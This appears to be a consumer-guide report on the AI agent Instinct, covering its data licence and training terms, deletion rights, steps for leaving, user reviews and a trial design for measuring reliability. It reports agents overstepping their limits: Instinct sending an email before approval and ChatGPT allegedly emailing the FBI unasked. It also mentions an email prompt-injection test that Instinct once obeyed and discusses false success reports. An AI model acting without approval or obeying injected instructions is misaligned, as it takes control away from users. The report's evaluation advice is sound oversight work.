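Neither Zeeb nor Captain Compliance reports testing the new control. A user can test part of it by downloading a data export, deleting the imported data, and downloading a second export to see whether the emails are gone.

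### How the terms read in August and September

In August, testers shared on X screenshots of Instinct's terms of service. The terms gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce, publish, distribute and modify users' materials, and to train models on them. Zeeb adds that the licence was transferable and sub-licensable, so Instinct could pass these rights to another company, such as a buyer.

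An agent needs some licence, because it can't forward a user's photo to a florist without permission to copy it. But that licence could end when the user closes the account. "Perpetual" means the licence has no end date and "irrevocable" means the user can't withdraw it, and neither is necessary for booking a restaurant. Lawyers often draft such clauses broadly to avoid gaps, so the word "publish" isn't evidence that Instinct planned to publish anyone's mail, but users still have to rely on the company not to do so.

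On 26 August, Instinct revised its privacy policy. Under that version, the company trains its models on data from users by default, and users can opt out in the settings. The opt-out has four limits:

- It applies only from that point on, and Instinct may go on using models it has already trained on the user's data.
- It doesn't cover material flagged for safety review, which the company may still use for training.
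- It covers only model training, so Instinct can still use the data to improve the service in other ways.
- It may make the service less able to handle the user's particular needs, according to the company.

Someone who joined on 1 September and opted out on 1 October would have left a month of conversations available for training, so it makes sense to opt out on the first day. Zeeb and Norton both report that Instinct also excludes anything in the Vault from training.

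It is unclear how much of this was new on 26 August. Zeeb's article, dated 20 August, describes nearly the same opt-out, but it also mentions later events, so it may describe the revised documents.

Under the terms as they stood on 2 September, which Norton quotes, the company "may still use the indexed Connected Service Input data" after a user disconnects an account, unless the user follows the instructions to request deletion. This matches what Vo found. A user who disconnects and does nothing else has therefore agreed to let the company keep and use the copies.

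Norton sells a rival assistant, so it has a reason to quote the most alarming sentence, but the quotation is specific enough to check. Its article doesn't mention the perpetual licence, so we can't tell from it whether the licence was still in the terms by then.

The terms may well have changed again since September. A new user can search the current version for "perpetual", "irrevocable" and "indexed". Saving a dated copy is also useful because Instinct promises only "reasonable efforts" to notify users of material changes to its privacy policy.

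### Why Gmail has more protection than other data

The clearest restriction in Instinct's policy comes from Google. Developers who obtain data through Google's programming interfaces have to follow its User Data Policy, which includes a set of "Limited Use" requirements. Instinct says it complies, and lists what this means for its users:

- It doesn't use data from these interfaces to train, fine-tune or evaluate AI models.
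- It doesn't use the data for advertising.
- Outside companies that process the data for Instinct, including the providers of its AI models, may use it only to help deliver the service, or for purposes such as security and legal compliance.

These limits don't stop Instinct from storing the data. It could keep searchable copies of Vo's emails, which came from Google, without training on them. A promise not to train therefore doesn't help a user who wants the copies deleted.

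The protection also depends on how an email reaches Instinct. Dana's message could arrive in at least four ways:

1. The agent reads it through the Gmail connection. The training exclusion applies.
2. The user forwards it to the agent's own address. Instinct then receives it as an ordinary email, and the exclusion may not apply.
3. The user texts a screenshot of it. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the picture came from the user.
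4. The agent logs in to Gmail with the user's password and reads the page. Nothing has passed through Google's programming interfaces, so the exclusion may not apply here either.

Instinct hasn't explained how it treats the last three. It is also unclear how it treats summaries. When the agent reads Dana's email through the connection and texts the user that the deposit is $2,400, that text is part of a conversation, which Instinct may train on, but it is also derived from Google data. The policy bars Instinct from giving "raw or derived" Google data to outside AI companies for training, but its promise about Instinct's own models refers only to information "received" from Google.

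Zeeb found no equivalent exclusion for Microsoft accounts, messaging apps, screen captures, audio or location. If one spouse connects Gmail and the other connects Outlook, the same invitation could be excluded from training in the Gmail account but available for it in the Outlook account, so the opt-out matters much more to the spouse with Outlook. The August policy also predates Instinct's bank connection through Plaid, so anyone who has connected a bank may want to look for a newer version that covers transactions.

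None of these settings gives Dana a choice. Instinct stores her emails because her client connected a mailbox, and she may never have heard of the service.

### Deletion rights and a perpetual licence

Several US states give residents the right to have companies delete their personal data. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, argues that a perpetual and irrevocable licence is hard to reconcile with these laws if Instinct treats copied mail as training material it may keep.

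In principle, the licence and a deletion law can both apply. The licence permits the company to use the material but doesn't oblige it to keep any, while the law can require the company to erase personal data whatever the contract permits. In California, a contract can't waive the right to deletion, so the company couldn't refuse a valid request just by citing the licence. The company could still keep some records, such as those it needs for security or to meet a legal duty.

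But the law may not cover Instinct yet. California's applies to a business that had more than about $26 million in revenue the previous year, that buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. Shinn registered the company only in April 2026, it has disclosed no revenue, and it says it doesn't sell users' information. Other states set different thresholds. Users can still send a request, since the company has promised to delete their Google data when asked, wherever they live.

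Removing an email's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the stored email, because the model has no separate record of each text it learned from. Reliably removing one person's influence would mean retraining the model without that person's data, which is expensive. Instinct's policy doesn't promise to do this, even for people who opt out.

Enforcing a request could also be difficult. Zeeb reports that the terms require binding arbitration and waive class actions, so a user would probably have to pursue a dispute over retained emails individually, though complaining to a state regulator is cheaper.

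### The report of a stranger's document

According to an unconfirmed report from September 2026, Instinct showed a user a stranger's financial document. The screenshots don't show whether the document was real.

If it was real, the software may have searched the wrong person's records. A service that stores many people's mail together has to restrict every search to one user, and one missing restriction can expose someone else's data. This would be far worse than Vo's case, in which the copies went only to her.

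The model may also have invented the document, since language models can produce a convincing bank statement with a name, an address and a balance. Or the document may have been in the user's own mailbox because someone had sent it to the wrong address.

A screenshot looks the same in all three cases. A real name wouldn't distinguish them either, since a model can make up a name that happens to belong to someone. Better evidence would be an account number that the bank confirms, or Instinct's logs, which should show whether the software retrieved a file and whose it was. Without either, the report is a reason to ask how Instinct separates its users' data, but it isn't good evidence of a leak.

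### Leaving Instinct

Someone like Bhatia, who was impressed by Instinct but "slightly uncomfortable" with it, could keep using the agent while opting out of training and deleting imported data from time to time. However, the agent may copy the mail again while the account stays connected.

Anyone who wants to leave should first download a data export and save the confirmation numbers of future bookings. They should also replace the agent's email address with their own on any account the agent opened for them.

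Instinct's policy explains how to revoke Google access and delete the account. The other steps and their order are based on how agents like this work.

1. **Cancel background tasks.** Ask the agent to list every scheduled task, reminder and unfinished job, cancel them all, and then ask for the list again. Otherwise a morning summary may continue from stored copies, as Vo's probably did. Tell any business that is still waiting for an answer from the agent to write to you instead.
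2. **Remove payment details.** A card number may be in the settings, in the Vault, in an old text message and in shop accounts that the agent used. If it is hard to find them all, ask the bank for a new number. Check first that no hotel needs the old card for an upcoming stay.
3. **Delete imported data.** Use the control in the settings, and take a screenshot of any confirmation. Do this while the account is still connected, in case the control disappears with the connection.
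4. **Revoke access at each service.** Remove Instinct from Google's list of connected programs, then do the same at Microsoft, Plaid and anywhere else you connected it. Change every password you shared and sign out other devices. Turn off any forwarding rules and calendar sharing you set up for the agent, because these work without a token. Then look at Instinct's settings again, since the agent may have copied more mail between steps 3 and 4.
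5. **Close the account.** Before closing it, ask the agent about a few distinctive old emails and about one that arrived after you revoked access. If it knows about the new one, it still has some way into the mailbox. If it knows about the old ones, copies remain. Then delete the account in the settings and send the company a written deletion request that names emails, conversations, memory, recordings and the Vault. The request gives you a dated record if there is a dispute later.
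6. **Check for continued activity.** Watch the Sent folder, the card statement and the login records of important accounts for at least five weeks, because a monthly task may not show itself sooner. A new summary, charge or login means that one of the earlier steps failed.

Users who connected a work account should tell their employer, which may have to trace its own copies and report what data left the company.

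### What a user cannot verify

The questions in step 5 can show that copies remain, but they can't prove that the copies are gone. Suppose the agent's search finds a stored email 80% of the time. If three old emails are still searchable and the searches are independent, the agent will miss all three only 0.8% of the time. Three misses therefore suggest that the emails are no longer searchable, but the agent would miss them whether the company had deleted them or only hidden them from search.

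A second data export has the same weakness because it contains only what the export software collects, which may not include backups, error logs or facts the model inferred. Companies commonly keep backups for weeks or months after deleting the live copy, so an email deleted from the service can still exist on a backup disk.

Users also can't inspect the systems of the companies that run Instinct's models. Instinct says it restricts what these companies may do with Google data, but it hasn't named them, so users can't look up how long each one keeps the text it processes. No one outside Instinct can tell whether a conversation became training data before the user opted out.

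After the August reports, Instinct told the Wall Street Journal that it took the security concerns seriously. Captain Compliance points out that this statement doesn't replace a public description of what the company keeps and deletes. A useful description would give a deadline for erasing each kind of data, including backups. An outside auditor could then plant marked emails in test accounts, delete them through the settings, and search the company's storage for the marks.

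## What a month of use and other trials found

Instinct has not published a completion rate, so the best evidence of how well it works day to day comes from users' written accounts. Sanuj Bhatia used it for about a month through WhatsApp, with a Gmail account connected, and reviewed it for the technology site Android Authority on 17 October 2026.

### A month with WhatsApp and Gmail

Bhatia had avoided AI agents until then, mostly because there was already so much AI around. Besides the morning email summaries and the claims for missing airline points, Bhatia asked Instinct to watch flight prices and deal with customer support. It also collected insurance quotes and drew up shortlists of hotels and Airbnbs for a bachelor trip. The most ambitious job was an interactive wedding invitation that guests could open in a browser. No vendor Bhatia contacted could make one within the budget, but Instinct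 helped put one together.

Bhatia's verdict was "extremely good, with some big caveats". Bhatia was surprised by how well the agent handled most complicated tasks. The caveats were mainly about the inbox: Instinct could read very personal information, kept copies after the inbox was disconnected, and sent one reply before Bhatia approved it.

The review doesn't show how reliable the agent is. "Most" could mean six tasks in ten or nineteen in twenty, and Bhatia gives no task count, error rate or estimate of time saved. Bhatia also doesn't say whether the airlines credited the points. The review describes hotel shortlists, but no completed hotel booking or calendar work. A shortlist is much easier to get right than a booking because a bad suggestion does no harm. Someone planning a wedding has an unusual number of errands to hand over, so a person with a quieter month might benefit less.

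### A sceptic's week and a train ticket

Muñoz (2026), who writes a Spanish newsletter on product strategy, describes a week with Instinct in *Una mirada escéptica a los asistentes personales IA*. Muñoz put the agent aside on the first day because Claude or ChatGPT could already do everything it offered. Three days later, Muñoz asked it to find someone to service the air conditioning. Within minutes it found three suppliers, drafted an email and asked for permission to send it. Muñoz edited the email and approved it, and the first reply came within hours.

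That afternoon, Muñoz sent a photo of a handwritten list of about ten things a child needed for music school. The agent found shops that stocked them and filled an online basket, which Muñoz would have expected to take a couple of hours. Later in the week it handled a complaint about shoes that were falling apart after nine months. It found the receipt in Muñoz's email, worked out how to contact the manufacturer and wrote the claim. The manufacturer offered a voucher for the full price.

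Muñoz counts all three tasks as solved, but only the shoe claim clearly reached a final result. The air conditioning task had only reached a first quote, and Muñoz doesn't say whether the order in the basket went through. In one clear case that week, the agent asked before sending an email, which Bhatia's agent failed to do that same autumn.

Business Standard's *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (2026) is more precise because it counts failed attempts. Its reporter, Ajinkya Kawale, wanted a Tatkal ticket, the short-notice kind that Indian Railways releases at 10 a.m. on the day before a journey. These tickets are so scarce that some people run illegal bots to get them. Kawale gave the agent the login for the railway's booking site and hoped it would reach the payment page within two minutes of logging in.

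According to its own logs, the agent crashed twice before it opened a browser. The site then blocked it 30 times across 22 browser sessions because the site's filter couldn't distinguish the agent from a malicious bot. The page loaded 11 minutes after sales opened. The agent looked through 34 trains, found no seats on Kawale's first choice and switched within 18 seconds to the second, which had 12 tickets left. It reached the payment page four and a half minutes after logging in and sent a QR code over WhatsApp. Kawale entered a PIN to pay, and the berth was confirmed 21 minutes after sales opened.

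The booking succeeded partly through luck, since a more popular train would probably have sold out during those first 11 minutes. The logs record many failures that Kawale wouldn't have noticed from the ticket alone. The agent got the ticket by persisting, though similar behavior got another user's Resy account suspended. Payment was the safest part of the process, because nothing could be charged until Kawale typed the PIN. Business Standard reports that Instinct completed every other task Kawale tried over a few weeks, such as tracking company filings and ordering food, but doesn't say how many there were.

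### Comparison with rival agents

In September, Peter Yang compared four agents for Creator Economy and read their privacy policies. Yang ended up using them for quite different things.

| Agent | What Yang uses it for | What Yang avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct | Personal errands, such as cinema tickets | Trusting it with much beyond errands |
| Grok Bot, a team of bots on a cloud computer | Family errands, monitoring and other jobs that run in the cloud | Sharing sensitive data, such as finances |
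| ChatGPT Work and Codex | More than 90% of work | Entering passwords and login codes in the cloud browser |
| Hermes, an open-source agent on a computer at home | Daily briefings and weekly reports | No particular limit mentioned |

Yang found Instinct simple, resourceful and proactive, but less transparent, because it hides the complexity of scheduled tasks and web browsing. Yang cares more about how an agent gets access than about which agent it is. Yang lets ChatGPT see bank data through Plaid, after turning off the setting that allows training on it, but dislikes typing a password into any company's cloud computer, including Instinct's.

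Instinct isn't the only agent reported to have acted without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without permission. A single unconfirmed claim can't show which agent does this more often.

Yang also repeated Alex Cohen's test, in which Instinct had followed instructions that arrived by email. The attack failed this time, and Creator Economy concludes that the company seems to have fixed the problem. A differently worded email might still work.

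The comparison is already out of date. *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that since 28 October, OpenAI's Pro subscribers have been able to text its Dot agent through iMessage and RCS, a newer alternative to SMS. They can send it photos and voice messages, give it tasks and receive updates they didn't ask for. Texting an agent was a large part of Instinct's appeal, so ChatGPT Pro subscribers now have less reason to look for an invitation to Instinct. We still don't know which agent makes the fewest mistakes, because Yang didn't give all four the same tasks and count the results.

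### Enthusiasts, critics and invitations

Bhatia, Muñoz, Kawale and Yang found Instinct useful, especially for tedious jobs that involve forms or contacting businesses. Bhatia and Yang liked how natural the conversation felt but worried about access. Muñoz worried more about the business model, and would pay for each use but doubts that someone who books two restaurants and one trip a year needs an assistant.

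None of them is a typical user, and the way people join Instinct makes typical users hard to find. Invitations pass from one user to the next, presumably to people who might like the product. البيان's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026), an article in an Emirati newspaper, describes influencers handing out invitations as gifts to their followers, although the company says it doesn't pay influencers. Neely's enthusiastic post ends with an invitation link. Yang offered access to paying subscribers, and so did Dominguez (2026), who writes the newsletter The AI Corner. An invitation is a better gift if the product is good, which gives these writers some reason to praise it even if they are sincere. (Yang was also giving away free months of Grok Bot, and still criticised both agents.)

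Instinct's customers are also unusual. Dominguez cites the founder's figure that people who buy things through Instinct spend more than $1,300 a month on average, and few households would let an assistant spend that much.

Published accounts can make Instinct look more reliable than it is if satisfied users are more likely to write them. For example, if Instinct works well for half its users, and those satisfied users are four times as likely as the rest to publish an account, 80% of published accounts would be favourable.

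Collections of complaints have the opposite bias. Direct Message News says of the cancelled flight, the restaurant fee and the Resy suspension, "These are not edge cases. They are the product." Three failures can't support that conclusion unless we also know how many tasks went well.

### A two-week trial

Prospective users can get more relevant evidence by counting results on their own tasks. Pogue (2026) set a useful precedent in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* by giving Apple's new Siri 125 tests, then publishing a log of requests from one day. But Pogue deliberately chose a hectic day to show Siri's potential. A fairer trial would fix the list of tasks in advance and record every one, including dull tasks and failures.

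Thirty tasks in two weeks is about two a day. Each task should include something the agent needs approval for, because otherwise you can't tell whether it asks first.

| Area | Number | Suitable tasks | How to keep the risk low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 12 | Answer friends who know about the trial; ask shops simple questions | Use a secondary mailbox and nothing confidential |
| Calendar | 8 | Add, move and cancel events with a willing friend as the guest, including one in another time zone | Use a separate calendar |
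| Bookings | 10 | Make four reservations the user really wants; fill four shopping baskets without paying; ask about cancellation terms twice | Store no card and choose free cancellation |

The questions about cancellation terms check for the mistake that made one user lose a flight, so they should be about bookings the user is willing to lose. Before the first task, the user should give the agent the SEND rule for emails and extend it to bookings, purchases, cancellations and calendar changes.

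The user then records four things for each task:

- Whether the agent completed it, according to the Sent folder, the calendar or the restaurant. If the agent reported success and was wrong, the user should note that separately, since a false report is worse than an admitted failure.
- How many corrections it needed.
- How many minutes it saved. This is the time the job would have taken by hand, minus the time spent giving instructions, checking and repairing mistakes. A 20-minute job that takes three minutes to explain and four to check saves 13 minutes.
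- Whether the agent did anything without approval, even if it was what the user wanted.

People often misjudge how long a chore takes, so they should write down their guess before the agent starts. It also helps to time themselves doing five or six extra tasks by hand, chosen at random from a longer list.

Two weeks is a sensible length for the trial because it would end at about the time many people decide to hand over their most sensitive permissions. Users generally take two to three weeks to do so, according to 虎嗅网.

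### What 30 tasks without an unapproved action would prove

The earlier calculation for ten test emails also applies to all 30 tasks. If the agent's true probability of taking an unapproved action is *p* per task, its probability of completing the trial without taking one is (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| True rate of unapproved actions | Chance of none in 30 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
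| 10% | 4% |

Thirty tasks without an unapproved action rule out a rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 for the rate *p*, which gives 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation.

A 10% rate of unapproved actions would be terrible in an assistant that sends several emails a day. To rule out a rate above 1%, the user would need 299 tasks in a row without an unapproved action, or about 20 weeks at the same pace. The limit also depends on how many tasks gave the agent a chance to overstep. If only 12 of the 30 required approval and the agent overstepped in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

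If the agent takes one unapproved action in 30 tasks, the upper limit on its true rate of unapproved actions rises to about 15%. If it completes 27 of the 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate runs from about 73% to 98%.

These limits apply only to tasks like those in the trial, because an agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks, as it did on τ-bench. Reliability can also change over time, such as when the company switches models or the conversation grows very long.

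### When to widen or withdraw access

Widening access would be reasonable if the agent took no unapproved actions, reported no false successes, completed at least 27 tasks and saved enough time to matter. The threshold of 27 is a judgment, and someone with very tedious chores might accept fewer. The user can then add one permission at a time, perhaps the main calendar first and a card with a low limit later. Each new permission needs its own count because the earlier tasks didn't test it. The user should keep requiring approval for purchases and for emails to new people, since even a perfect trial can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

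The user should revoke access the same day if the agent shares confidential information, spends money or cancels something without approval, or if it goes ahead after the user has said no.

Whether to continue after a harmless slip is less clear. Katie Jacobs Stanton disconnected her mailbox after one, while Bhatia added a rule and continued. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who continues should go back to low-risk tasks and restart the count. A second slip soon afterwards would be a good reason to stop. So would a trial that saved almost no time, because the agent's access would then carry risk with little benefit.

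Disconnecting Google may now leave less data with Instinct than it did in August. According to البيان, Instinct says in its privacy policy, revised on 17 November, that it stops using and keeping data it received directly from Google Workspace once the user disconnects, unless the law requires otherwise. Data from other services may remain until the user asks Instinct to delete it, so a trial that connects only Google should be easier to undo.
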